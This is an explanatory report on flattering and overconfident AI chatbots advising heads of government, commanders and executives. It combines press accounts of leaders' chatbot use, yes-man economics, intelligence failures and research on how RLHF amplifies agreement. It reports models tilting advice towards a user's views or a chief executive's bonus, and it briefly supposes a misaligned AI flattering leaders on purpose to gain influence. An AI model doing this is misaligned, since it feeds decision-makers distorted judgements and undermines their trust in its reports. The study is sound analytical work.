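# Flattering and Overconfident AI Advisers to Leaders in High-Stakes Decisions

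## What a flattering or overconfident adviser is, and who already consults AI

Heads of government, ministers, military commanders and company executives now put questions to large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and Elon Musk's Grok. Many of these questions are about facts or wording. Others are about a decision the person is weighing, and the chatbot then acts as an adviser to a leader, meaning anyone whose decision binds a state, an armed force or a large organisation. Its advice can be flattering, meaning that it fits what the user seems to want, or overconfident, meaning that it expresses more certainty than the chatbot's accuracy warrants. In *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, the political scientist Yarhi-Milo (2026) fears that AI could combine the two faults by returning leaders' own assumptions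 to them "with the authority of objective analysis".

### Flattery and overconfidence are separate faults

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to fit its answer to the user's views or wishes at the expense of accuracy or good advice. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?*, a study by the German and Swiss campaign group AlgorithmWatch, also counts implicit preferences, which the phrasing of a request can reveal. *AI sycophancy*, a TechTarget guide for executives, gives the example of a chief executive who types "explain why divestment is correct". Complying with that request is arguably no more wrong than a lawyer writing a brief for one side. It becomes a problem when the executive treats the one-sided answer as an impartial assessment.

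A well-calibrated adviser's stated confidence matches its accuracy, so about 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence prove true. If only 60% do, the adviser is overconfident. Overconfidence is separate from taking the leader's side. An adviser that warns a minister, with 95% confidence, that a reform the minister favors will fail is disagreeing with the minister, but it is still badly overconfident if only 60% of such warnings come true.

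An AI adviser can flatter in cautious language, as one of AlgorithmWatch's small tests shows. The organisation asked a model to answer two emails about AI regulation. The email from the office of Saskia Esken, of Germany's centre-left SPD, favoured strong rules and raised concerns about market concentration. The one from the office of Friedrich Merz, of the centre-right CDU, raised concerns about the burden of compliance. Both emails asked what the evidence most strongly supports and said the office wanted to acknowledge uncertainties. The model labelled both of its conclusions "Medium confidence", but it supported strong regulation in its reply to Esken's office and opposed sweeping regulation in its reply to Merz's.

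The test has weaknesses. Its prompt instructed the model to be "maximally helpful to this recipient", which encourages it to tailor its answer. The emails also contained different worries as well as different names, so it is unclear which of these changed the verdict. AlgorithmWatch also reports similar changes that had no such effect. But an official who saw only one of the two replies would have found nothing in its tone to distrust.

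Not every shift of this sort is flattery. AlgorithmWatch also asked for a rating of an argument for nuclear power and changed only the institution credited with it. The argument scored 0.78 out of 1 when credited to a university economics institute and 0.58 when credited to a foundation that usually opposes nuclear power. The user's wishes were the same both times, so the difference was not flattery, but such unstable judgement is still a problem for anyone relying on it.

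### What an echo does to information

A simple calculation shows why flattery does more than feed a leader's vanity. Suppose a leader gives a plan a 50% chance of being good and asks an adviser who is right 80% of the time. The adviser says "yes" to 80% of good plans and 20% of bad ones, so a "yes" is four times as likely if the plan is good. Bayes' rule multiplies the leader's odds by this number, called the likelihood ratio. A "yes" therefore raises the odds from 1:1 to 4:1, or an 80% chance that the plan is good.

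Now suppose half of the adviser's answers merely echo the leader's hope that the plan is good. The adviser then says "yes" to 90% of good plans (all of the echoed answers and 80% of the honest ones) and to 60% of bad plans (all of the echoed answers and 20% of the honest ones). A "yes" is now only 1.5 times as likely for a good plan as for a bad one, so the leader's belief that the plan is good should rise only to 60%. A leader who is unaware of the echoing will still be 80% confident, and will expect 20 of every 100 plans that receive a "yes" to turn out bad, when the actual number is 40.

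| Share of answers that echo | "Yes" to a good plan | "Yes" to a bad plan | Likelihood ratio | Belief that a "yes" justifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 20% | 4 | 80% |
| A quarter | 85% | 40% | 2.1 | 68% |
| Half | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 60% |
| Three quarters | 95% | 80% | 1.2 | 54% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 1 | 50% |

An objection from a known flatterer deserves as much attention as one from an honest adviser. The flatterer never says "no" when it is echoing the leader, so any "no" is its honest judgment and still lowers the leader's belief from 50% to 20%. It says "no" half as often as an honest adviser does, in a quarter of cases instead of half.

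An adviser can flatter without being overconfident. With the same numbers, an adviser who echoes the leader half the time could attach "60% confident" to every "yes" and "80% confident" to every "no" and be perfectly calibrated. Overconfidence is also easier to correct. If an honest adviser is right 80% of the time but always claims 95%, a leader who has kept a record can read 95% as 80% and lose no information. A leader who learns about the echoing can discount a "yes" to 60%, which corrects the false belief but doesn't recover the evidence lost when the adviser echoed instead of giving an honest judgment.

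The example is simplified. It assumes that the leader always hopes for the same answer and that the adviser echoes that hope at random, whereas a real chatbot may do so more for some users and questions than for others.

### What leaders have said about their own use

In August 2025 the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told a newspaper that he used ChatGPT and the French service LeChat quite often, though only for a "second opinion". Min reports in *Sweden’s prime minister uses ChatGPT. How else are governments using chatbots?* that his sample questions were what others had done and whether his side should think the complete opposite. Asking for the opposite view seems a sensible guard against flattery. Critics of his chatbot use said that Swedes had elected him, not ChatGPT. His press secretary said he used the chatbot as a sounding board and gave it no security-sensitive information.

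Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, described heavier use in an interview with *Die Zeit* cited by AlgorithmWatch. He said he often spends one to two hours a day with chatbots, Claude in particular, to structure his thoughts. He supplies loose ideas, asks for a structure and two or three additions, reflects, and repeats the process four or five times. When AlgorithmWatch filed a freedom-of-information request for his prompts, the ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his role as minister. Both statements can be true only if the use he described was outside that role.

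The fullest public record of a leader consulting AI comes from South Korea. On 21 October 2026 President Lee Jae Myung posted an answer from Gemini under the heading "I asked Gemini". The opposition had objected to his having the heads of the new serious crimes and prosecution agencies attend Cabinet meetings, because those agencies might have to investigate the government. *李대통령 "중수청장 국무회의 배석불가는 억지"…AI답변 공개* (임, 2026) reports that Gemini's answer described the objection as unconstitutional and as sophistry.

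Opponents then asked Gemini themselves. *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (Yi, 2026) reports that Gemini warned one politician about perceptions of compromised independence and told another that regular attendance was inappropriate. A third politician, Na Kyung-won, accused Lee of getting "a biased answer through a biased question". The newspaper *Chosun Ilbo* asked plainly whether it was right for the agency heads to attend. According to a Chinese account of its report, 观察者网's *事关国政，李在明：我问过AI了* (2026), Gemini replied that the practice was uncommon and that such officials do not, in principle, attend.

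This case is not quite a clean demonstration of sycophancy. Whether the law lets a president summon agency heads is a different question from whether he should, and the answers to both may be right. Still, everyone who published an answer published one that suited them. Han (2026), in *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling*, cites two Carnegie Endowment researchers who say that chatbots can respond differently even to identical questions. Gemini's answer to Lee is striking for its tone, which turned an arguable legal point into a denunciation of his critics. Lee's office said that he had only checked facts about the law, and Lee said that he had already known the answer. By that account, Gemini served him more as an ally in a quarrel than as an adviser.

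Donald Trump told reporters in September 2026, "I use AI. Yes, I do," but declined to explain how. Han also mentions Senator Tommy Tuberville, who consults ChatGPT on long drives to learn about subjects such as Medicare.

The best-known remark by a commander came from Major General Hank Taylor, then the top US Army officer in Korea, who said at an army convention in October 2025, "Chat and I are really close lately." *GenAI.mil* (2026), an opinion piece in Small Wars Journal, reports that Taylor spoke of predicting logistical shortfalls and using the chatbot for personal decisions, and that he encouraged subordinates to do the same. The article warns that senior officers now have a "yes man" on call at all hours.

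### Use by staffs, armed forces and companies

A leader can receive a chatbot's advice without using one. AlgorithmWatch describes Redbox, a British government tool for research and summaries, which had over 6,000 users and 30,000 messages a week in summer 2025. The government was winding it down by October, partly because commercial products had become freely available to departments. Min reports that OpenAI offered the entire US federal workforce a year of ChatGPT for one dollar.

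The US military has moved in the same direction. The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform for its staff, with a version of Gemini as the first product. Its January 2026 AI strategy made the platform a priority project, along with a project to build AI agents for battle management and decision support. A decision-support system sorts information or proposes options, but a person still formally makes the decision. The strategy is evidence of the Pentagon's intentions, but it provides little information about how much any commander relies on such advice.

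TechTarget cites a 2026 Deloitte survey of more than 9,000 business and human-resources leaders, in which 60% of executives regularly used AI to support their decisions. The figure is loose because "support" could mean anything from a sales forecast to a conversation about whether to dismiss a colleague.

Much documented use is trivial. *New Scientist* obtained seven ChatGPT prompts written by Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, including requests for podcasts to appear on and a definition of digital inclusion. The government refused broader requests as "vexatious", according to AlgorithmWatch. In November 2026 a photographer caught an aide to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking ChatGPT to make a speech "a little more emotive", which is a request for editing rather than policy advice. *No 10 says PM writes 'most of his own speeches'* (Lloyd, 2026) reported Downing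 Street's reply that Burnham wrote most of his speeches himself.

### What others have reported or inferred

The most consequential case rests on accounts from unnamed officials. *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report* (Cortellessa, 2026) reports that TIME found Trump had spent hours questioning Grok at an Oval Office meeting with Musk in December 2025. *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) reproduces the original passage, in which Trump asks how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. Grok reportedly answered that Venezuelans widely disliked Maduro, whom it called a repressive dictator, and that his fall would probably please many of them. US forces seized Maduro the following month, and celebrations broke out. Officials said Trump came away thinking Grok was "ingenious".

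A letter from House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026) treats Trump's exchange with the chatbot as advice on the raid and demands that the White House preserve the prompts and answers. The letter is partisan and relies on press reports. The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026), an AFP dispatch, notes that no evidence has emerged that the chatbot determined the raid. Without the prompts, outsiders cannot tell whether Trump's wording signalled the answer he hoped for.

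Trump's reported admiration still deserves scrutiny, because one welcome prediction that comes true is a poor reason to trust the next. An honest adviser who is right 80% of the time approves 80% of good plans, while a flatterer who only echoes the leader approves all of them. So when a plan succeeds, an earlier "yes" is slightly more likely to have come from the flatterer.

The claim that a chatbot supplied the US tariff formula of April 2025 is weaker still. Observers worked backwards from the Trump administration's tariff rates to a simple formula and found that several chatbots gave the same one when asked how to solve trade deficits. AlgorithmWatch, which repeats the story, calls it "admittedly unprovable". The match isn't strong evidence, because officials may well have reached such a simple formula on their own. Even if the story is true, it is a poor example of flattery. The chatbots'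 answers included warnings that the formula was extremely simplistic and risky, so whoever ignored those warnings would be at fault.

### The chain from training to crisis

None of these cases shows a chatbot talking a leader into a disaster. For that to happen, several things have to go wrong in turn:

1. Training has to leave the model with a habit of agreeing, of sounding too sure, or both.
2. That habit has to shape the answer when a leader asks about a real decision, outside the artificial prompts of a test.
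3. The leader has to trust the answer more than it deserves. One who applies the right discount ends up with less information, but without the false 80%.
4. The group around the leader has to miss the error or repeat it. AlgorithmWatch warns that apparent consensus may only reflect officials prompting chatbots in similar ways.
5. The mistaken belief has to drive a decision in a crisis, when there is little time to check and the act may be impossible to undo.

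Breaking the chain at any point can stop the harm, and an AI system assigned to argue against the favoured plan might do this. The chain could also begin with a misaligned AI, one pursuing a goal of its own, that deliberately flatters a leader to gain trust or influence. Such an AI would have reason to choose when to flatter.

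## Why human advisers tell leaders what they want to hear

Economists have explained how competent, well-meaning advisers come to tell leaders what they want to hear. Their explanations do not require the leader to be vain or the adviser to be dishonest. They account for part of what went wrong in two intelligence failures, Israel's in 1973 and the American and British one over Iraq in 2002, but other parts were simply errors.

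### An adviser whom the boss judges by agreement

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, studied a firm that wants a worker to find something out but has only a supervisor's opinion to tell it how well the worker did. *Why Yes Men*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, by the economist Robin Hanson, sets out the logic, which goes roughly like this:

1. A boss needs to estimate some number, such as the cost of a reform.
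2. A subordinate can study the question, and harder work gives a more accurate answer.
3. The boss has a rougher estimate of the same number.
4. Nobody will learn the true number in time to settle pay or promotion, so the boss rewards the subordinate for coming close to the boss's own estimate.
5. The subordinate picks up hints about what the boss thinks and moves the report towards it.

The fourth step does little harm without the fifth. A subordinate who doesn't know the boss's view does best to report the finding honestly, because both are trying to find the same truth.

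Suppose a minister's hunch about a project's cost is typically off by 2 billion and an official's study by 1 billion. The study puts the cost at 10 billion. The official gathers from remarks in meetings that the minister expects about 6 billion, though this guess about the minister's hunch is itself typically off by 2.2 billion. An honest official would treat the hunch as a little extra evidence and report 9.6 billion. An official who wants to match the minister's hunch as closely as possible would report 8 billion.

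A minister who knows how the official shades reports can only partly correct for it, because the minister cannot see exactly what the official guessed. The last column of the table gives the typical error that remains after the minister combines report and hunch in the best possible way.

| Typical error in the official's guess at the hunch | Cost the official reports | Minister's remaining error |
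|---|---|---|
| No guess at all | 10 billion | 0.9 billion |
| 2.2 billion | 8 billion | 1.6 billion |
| 1 billion | 6.7 billion | 1.9 billion |
| None (the official knows it is 6 billion) | 6 billion | 2 billion |

In the bottom row the minister has paid for a study and received the hunch back.

A larger bonus makes the subordinate work harder on the question, but it also gives them more reason to work out what the boss thinks. Prendergast therefore concludes that a firm may do better without incentive pay, accepting less effort in return for honest reports.

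Hanson thinks the model doesn't explain why bosses surrounded by yes-men usually make their opinions plain. A boss who understood the problem would hide his opinion until the last moment. Hanson's explanation is that most bosses have bosses too, who will think less of a manager whose own staff disagree with him, and that even a chief executive has to impress investors.

Other economists doubted that the conflict between effort and honesty is unavoidable. *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* (Ewerhart and Schmitz, 2000) showed that a suitably designed contract can secure both. This is a serious objection to the theory, but it is less useful to a prime minister, who can't write an optimal contract for each official. *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Block, 2001) argued that firms full of yes-men lose money and tend to go bankrupt, so the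 lasting problem is in government, where no market corrects it.

Competition can also push advisers to tell clients what they want to hear. Cummins and Nyman (2002), in *The Dark Side of Competitive Pressure*, modelled two investment managers who share the client's profits and so want the client to do well. The client favours one of two projects, and a manager with evidence against it risks losing the client to a rival who recommends it. If the client is 60% sure of the favourite and each manager's private evidence is right 70% of the time, then by their formula a manager with contrary evidence still recommends the favourite in about 30% of cases. If the evidence is right 80% of the time, the managers recommend honestly, so expertise protects the client only when the expert knows a good deal more than the client does.

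Laboratory evidence supports the idea that people agree with superiors to gain rewards. In Robin, Rusinowska and Villeval's *Ingratiation and Favoritism* (2012), three workers performed a task and a manager decided which of them would get the highest payment. Before the decision, workers could see the manager's opinions on art and policy, and a majority moved their own closer to them. When payments were random, workers still conformed somewhat but much less, which suggests that most of the shift was strategic. Weaker performers shifted more. Most managers rewarded performance, but enough also rewarded agreement to sustain the behavior. Because the opinions had nothing to do with the task, the experiment shows ingratiation but not whether workers would distort evidence the manager needed.

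### Why advice grows vague

The subordinate in Prendergast's model does not care what the boss decides, but many advisers do. A general may want more aircraft than the minister would buy with the same information, so the minister has reason to doubt any precise claim the general makes about the threat.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much such an adviser can still convey. The adviser knows the truth, talking costs nothing, and the decision-maker knows about the adviser's bias. In equilibrium the adviser reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in a *Corrigendum* to the paper, repaired errors in the proof and confirmed the theorem.)

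Suppose a general advises a minister about a threat that is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100. The minister wants a response equal to the threat, and the general wants one 10 points higher. If the minister believed exact figures, the general would report a threat of 50 as 60. The minister would expect this and subtract 10, the general would then add more, and exact figures would lose their meaning.

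The general can credibly use two words, "low" for threats below 30 and "high" for the rest. The minister responds to "low" with 15 and to "high" with 65, the middle of each range. A general who sees a threat of exactly 30 wants a response of 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65, and so has no reason to prefer either word. The general prefers 15 for threats below 30 and 65 for threats above it, and so does best by reporting honestly.

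| Gap between what the general and the minister want | Most ranges the general can credibly distinguish |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 7 |
| 5 points | 3 |
| 10 points | 2 |
| 25 points or more | 1 |

When there is only one range, the general's words carry no information, which economists call babbling. McEntire (2024), in *Dysmemic Pressure*, sees babbling in companies where every project report says "on track", and argues that such habits last longest where consequences arrive late, as they do in strategic planning.

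An adviser may also truthfully report which way the evidence points but misrepresent how strong it is. Häfner and Taylor (2022) found in *On young Turks and yes men* that giving an adviser an incentive to research a costly project also tempts the adviser to overstate the size of the findings, though not to reverse them. Such exaggeration, which is close to what went wrong over Iraq, is hard to catch because the adviser is right about the direction.

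### Israel, October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. Israeli Military Intelligence had watched their armies gather but had judged war unlikely. It assumed that Egypt would not fight until it could strike deep into Israel from the air, especially its airfields, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Israelis came to call these assumptions the "concept".

The Cabinet asked the Agranat Commission (1974), led by Chief Justice Shimon Agranat, to examine what the authorities had known about the enemy's intentions and how they had assessed it. According to JTA's *Nation Stunned by Agranat Committee Report*, the commission's interim report blamed "a blind belief" in the concept. The error delayed the call-up of reserves and the movement of troops already near the borders. The commission also criticised the head of Military Intelligence, Eliyahu Zeira, for firmly promising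 the army advance warning, which the army had relied on in its planning.

Lower down the hierarchy, events fit Prendergast's model fairly well. An intelligence officer was reprimanded for predicting a Syrian attack, according to declassified testimony described in Keinon's *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning*. Lieutenant Binyamin Siman-Tov, a junior officer in Southern Command, wrote that Egypt's military exercise might conceal preparations for war, but his superior, David Gedalia, did not pass the warning on. The commission recommended dismissing four intelligence officers, including Gedalia, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission*.

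The model fits less well at the top, because Prime Minister Golda Meir and her ministers got the concept from Military Intelligence and did not press it on the agency. According to Ynetnews, the chief of staff, David Elazar, testified that he had expected the exercise to remain an exercise because Military Intelligence was certain it would. He had an interest in saying so, since his post was at risk, but the commission accepted a similar defence from the defence minister, Moshe Dayan. JTA's *Agranat Recommendations Released* reports that the commission cleared Dayan because he had acted on what Elazar and Zeira told him, but recommended that Elazar leave his post.

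The main fault in 1973 seems to have been overconfidence, which went uncorrected because of conformity inside the intelligence service. That reading needs some caution. The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War* criticizes the commission for concentrating on officers and leaving diplomacy and domestic politics in the background. The commission hardly looked at what ministers wanted, so it was unlikely to find that their wishes had mattered. Military Intelligence concluded that it needed more dissent and set up a unit to argue against its own assessments.

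### How the caveats on Iraq fell away

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment they had written in about three weeks. They judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion of March 2003, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme.

The classified estimate included some of the doubts, though it took patience to find them. Most agencies thought the aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were parts for uranium centrifuges. Specialists at the Department of Energy thought the tubes were probably for something else, and the State Department's intelligence bureau saw no compelling case that Iraq had restarted a full nuclear weapons programme.

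The public version of the 2002 US intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons dropped phrases such as "we judge", which had marked conclusions as opinions, and did not name the agencies that disagreed. The president's daily briefings were more alarming than the estimate. The commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb found that the briefings' headlines and repetition gave an impression of many sources where there were few, and that the briefings seemed to be "selling" intelligence to keep the president interested.

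Caveats can be lost entirely before advice reaches a leader. The claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories came largely from a single defector, code-named Curveball, whom German intelligence had questioned but American analysts had not. Some CIA officers doubted him, but their doubts did not reach Secretary of State Colin Powell before he presented the claim as fact to the UN Security Council in February 2003.

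Much the same happened in Britain. The Joint Intelligence Committee had told ministers in 2002 that the intelligence on Iraq's weapons was patchy. That September, Prime Minister Tony Blair wrote in the government's published dossier that the intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons. The review led by Lord Butler (2004) called it a serious weakness that the dossier left out the committee's warnings, and concluded that the dossier had put more weight on the intelligence than it could bear.

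This could happen without anyone lying. Each summary was shorter than the last, and qualifications are an obvious thing to cut. But people who shorten a text for a leader also choose what to keep, and in 2002 they all knew which statements the leaders needed.

### Pressure or honest error?

Politicisation of intelligence means bending assessments towards what policymakers prefer. The official inquiries into the Iraq intelligence failure mostly declined to call it politicisation, though their explanations differed.

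The US Senate Intelligence Committee (2004) found that the evidence did not support most of the estimate's main judgements. It found no evidence that officials had pressed analysts to change their judgements, but several of its Democratic members disputed that the question was closed. The committee blamed groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's name for a cohesive group's drive for agreement. It said a shared presumption led analysts to read ambiguous evidence as proof and to play down contrary evidence. In economics, Bénabou's *Groupthink* shows how denial of bad news can spread from person to person when one person's denial harms the others.

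The Silberman-Robb commission (2005) put more weight on poor analysis and poor sources than on political pressure. No analyst told it that such pressure had changed a judgement. But it said the climate had discouraged scepticism, and its mandate did not cover how policymakers used the intelligence. The Butler review also found no deliberate distortion in the British assessments.

These findings rule out fairly well that officials ordered analysts to change what they wrote. They are much weaker evidence against the kind of politicisation Prendergast described, in which a subordinate needs only a good idea of what the boss thinks. Analysts in 2002 could get that from a newspaper. An analyst who had shaded a judgement might not know it, or might not admit it to a commission.

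The political scientist Joshua Rovner, in *Fixing the Facts* (2011), argues that intelligence on Iraq did become politicised. The agencies had long suspected Iraq of hiding weapons, but had hedged. Their estimates became more certain in 2002, when the Bush and Blair governments were committing themselves in public, and Rovner finds too little new evidence to explain the change. He thinks leaders are most tempted to pressure intelligence agencies when they have promised a contested policy and need the agencies to agree publicly.

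Robert Jervis, in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), thinks that the analysts who judged that Iraq had banned weapons mostly made a reasonable but wrong inference. Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons, hidden weapons programmes and obstructed inspectors, so they took missing evidence as a sign of concealment. Intelligence services in countries that opposed the war believed much the same. The CIA also resisted the claim that Saddam was working with al-Qaeda, although the White House pushed it hard, which is not what we would expect if analysts had simply given way to pressure.

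Jervis's evidence explains well why analysts believed that Iraq had weapons, but less well why they became so sure of it. Rovner's evidence on timing helps explain that certainty. Jervis himself thinks that better analysis would have made the estimate less certain but would not have reversed it. Both accounts could therefore be partly right, since analysts may have reached their belief honestly and then become more certain of it because of politics. It is probably impossible to say how much politics contributed, because we can't observe what analysts would have concluded in 2002 under a president who had no view on Iraq.

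### What carries over to an AI adviser

Human advisers may flatter a leader to win a promotion or avoid a reprimand, but a chatbot has neither motive. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) describes human sycophancy as deliberate and goal-directed, and attributes AI sycophancy to system design, training data and training objectives.

But Prendergast's argument holds even without fear, as long as the judge rewards agreement for lack of a better measure of accuracy and the performer can tell what the judge thinks. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers. A rater who cannot check an answer is in much the same position as the boss with a rough hunch, so training favours whatever such raters approve of. Chatbots therefore learn to please before any leader uses them, rather than over a career as officials do. The competitive pressure in Cummins and Nyman's model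 also applies, since an AI company can lose customers to a rival with a more agreeable chatbot.

Crawford and Sobel's result applies less easily to AI advisers because it assumes that the adviser has a stake in the decision. An ordinary chatbot has no budget or service to defend, so when it is vague, there must be another explanation. The result would be relevant again for an AI that pursued a goal of its own.

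The remedies also differ for chatbots. A leader can promise an official that bad news will go unpunished, but making the same promise to a chatbot does not undo its training. Hanson's advice to hide one's opinion is much easier to follow with a chatbot. Officials who see a minister every day know what the minister wants, but a neutral question in a fresh chatbot conversation may not reveal it, unless the name of the office or the wording does. Caveats can still be lost, because an aide can cut them from a chatbot's answer as easily as from an analyst's.

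Researchers can also change the boss's interests and ask a model the same question again, which historians cannot do with the analysts of 2002. *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) asked eight models whether a fictional company should cut an investment. The cut would raise this year's profit but reduce later growth. In some trials, the company was about to miss a profit target by $30,000, which would cost the chief executive a $250,000 bonus. In others, it would reach the target without the cut. The study also varied whether the model reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor. Every version included an instruction to be objective.

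Models that reported to the chief executive cut 8.1 percentage points more of the budget when the bonus was at stake, while those that reported to the auditor cut 4.3 points more. The reporting line explains the 3.8-point difference, which is small and statistically weak (p = 0.065 on a one-sided test). A follow-up with four models gives firmer support. The models still reported to the chief executive, and the effect was 12.2 points when the bonus was the chief executive's and 4.2 points when it was a colleague's. When the investment had no bearing on the profit target, the bonus made no detectable difference.

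Three of the eight models showed no significant response to the bonus even when they reported to the chief executive, so the behaviour is not inevitable. All eight are older than the models leaders now use, and So and Imas picked them partly to include both responsive and unresponsive ones. Still, a model with nothing to gain sometimes favoured its supervisor's financial interest after reading two sentences about whom it worked for. A general reminder to consider all stakeholders barely helped. Telling the model that the bonus was a conflict of interest and must not influence its advice cut the effect of the bonus from 9.7 points to 1.9, which is useful to a leader who knows which of their interests to warn the model about.

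## How training on approval makes a model agreeable

A developer first trains a language model to continue passages from books and websites, which produces a base model. The developer then trains it on sample conversations so that it answers like an assistant, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually comes next and trains the assistant to give answers that human raters like. Like the boss in Prendergast's yes-man model, these raters often cannot check the answers they judge.

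### From comparisons to a reward

RLHF in its standard form has three steps:

1. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer.
2. The developer trains a reward model, which gives each answer a score, to predict those choices.
3. The developer trains the assistant to produce high-scoring answers while staying near its starting behaviour.

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns two scores into the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

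P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(reward of A − reward of B)))

Equal scores give 50%. The formula also works backwards. If raters pick A with probability p, then A's score must exceed B's by ln(p/(1−p)).

In the last step, training maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the old behaviour. A number called beta sets the size of that penalty. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the known solution to this problem:

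new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward / beta)

A small beta lets the reward dominate. (Their paper writes beta the other way up, so 0.2 here is 5 there.)

### How a 60% preference becomes 88% agreement

Suppose a minister wrongly tells a model that a reform will pay for itself. Before training, the model is equally likely to agree or to correct the minister. Raters who can't check the sums prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time, so the reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. With beta at 0.2, training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.405/0.2), or about 7.6. The odds rise from even to 7.6 to 1, so the model agrees about 88% of the time.

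| Raters who prefer the agreeing answer | Model agrees, beta = 1 | Beta = 0.5 | Beta = 0.2 | Beta = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 31% | 12% | 2% |
| 52% | 52% | 54% | 60% | 69% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 73% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 88% | 98% |

When beta is 1, the model reproduces the raters' split. Smaller values exaggerate the majority's preference, so a model trained on raters who lean towards correction would correct people nearly all the time. The values of beta here are illustrative, and real training reaches the optimum only approximately.

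The effect also depends on the starting odds. A model that has learned the facts well and agrees with the minister in only 1% of its answers would reach 7% after the same training. The effect is largest on questions where the model gives mixed answers before training, which probably include many of those that reach a leader.

The same tilt can make a good adviser's endorsement much less informative. Suppose a model endorses a good plan in 80% of its answers and a bad plan in 20%, and raters favour agreement by 60 to 40 whatever the plan's merits. After training with beta at 0.2, the model endorses good plans 97% of the time and bad ones 65% of the time. A "yes" was four times as likely for a good plan as for a bad one before training, but is only about 1.5 times as likely afterwards. That is roughly the ratio that would result if half the model's answers simply agreed with the leader regardless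 of the plan.

### When training amplifies agreement

Shapira and colleagues prove that training increases agreement with false beliefs when, among the answers the model already samples, agreement is positively correlated with exp(reward/beta), where a smaller beta means heavier training. Under light training, this means that agreeing answers score higher on average, but under heavy training a few very high scores can decide the outcome.

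For example, suppose every correcting answer scores 0.2, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth, which is unusually eloquent, scores 1. Corrections have the higher average, 0.2 against 0.1. If the model starts out equally likely to agree or correct, training with beta at 1 lowers agreement slightly, to 49%, but training with beta at 0.2 raises it to 85%, nearly all of it in the eloquent form. A developer who checked only the average scores would have expected agreement to fall in both cases.

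### The early evidence

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez and colleagues, 2022) tested whether models' answers to multiple-choice questions on politics, philosophy and language research matched the user's views. The questions followed a short biography of the user, who might be a 38-year-old doctoral student at MIT. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, summarise the result as showing that large models agreed with the user's stated opinion before any RLHF, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency.

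*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in freer conversation. The assistants praised a poem or an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When asked "Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. A user's tentative wrong guess cut accuracy by up to 27%. All five models are now long out of date, but the study also examined the raters, and that part is less dated.

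"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data, had GPT-4 label them on 23 features, and tested which features predicted the answer people chose. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. Truthfulness also helped an answer, and no single feature changed an answer's chances by more than about 6 percentage points. Training can amplify an effect of that size. By the formula above, if people prefer the agreeing answer 56% of the time, the trained model agrees 77% of the time when beta is 0.2.

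Sharma and colleagues then tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive flattering answer above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the flattering answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the flattering answer scored higher 45% of the time. Human raters also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

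Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects. Picking the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers made a model less likely to adopt a user's wrong guess, but reinforcement learning made Claude 2 more likely to tailor its feedback to the user's tastes and repeat their mistakes. Sharma and colleagues also found sycophancy before reinforcement learning began, so RLHF cannot be its only source.

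### What raters and reward models favour

Shapira and colleagues measured how often the condition for amplification holds. For each question containing a user's mistake, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger set increased agreement with the mistake on those questions but reduced it on the rest, which were the majority. RLHF therefore does not push models towards flattery on every question.

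The human data also provide weaker evidence that people prefer agreeable answers than is usually assumed. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three datasets of human choices and graded how much each answer validated the user. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one. The last column leaves out ties, which were the most common result in all three datasets.

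| Dataset | Gap | More agreeable answer wins, ties left out |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid crowdworkers) | 10.6 points | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena (volunteer users) | 8.6 points | 59% |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | 1.5 points | 52% |

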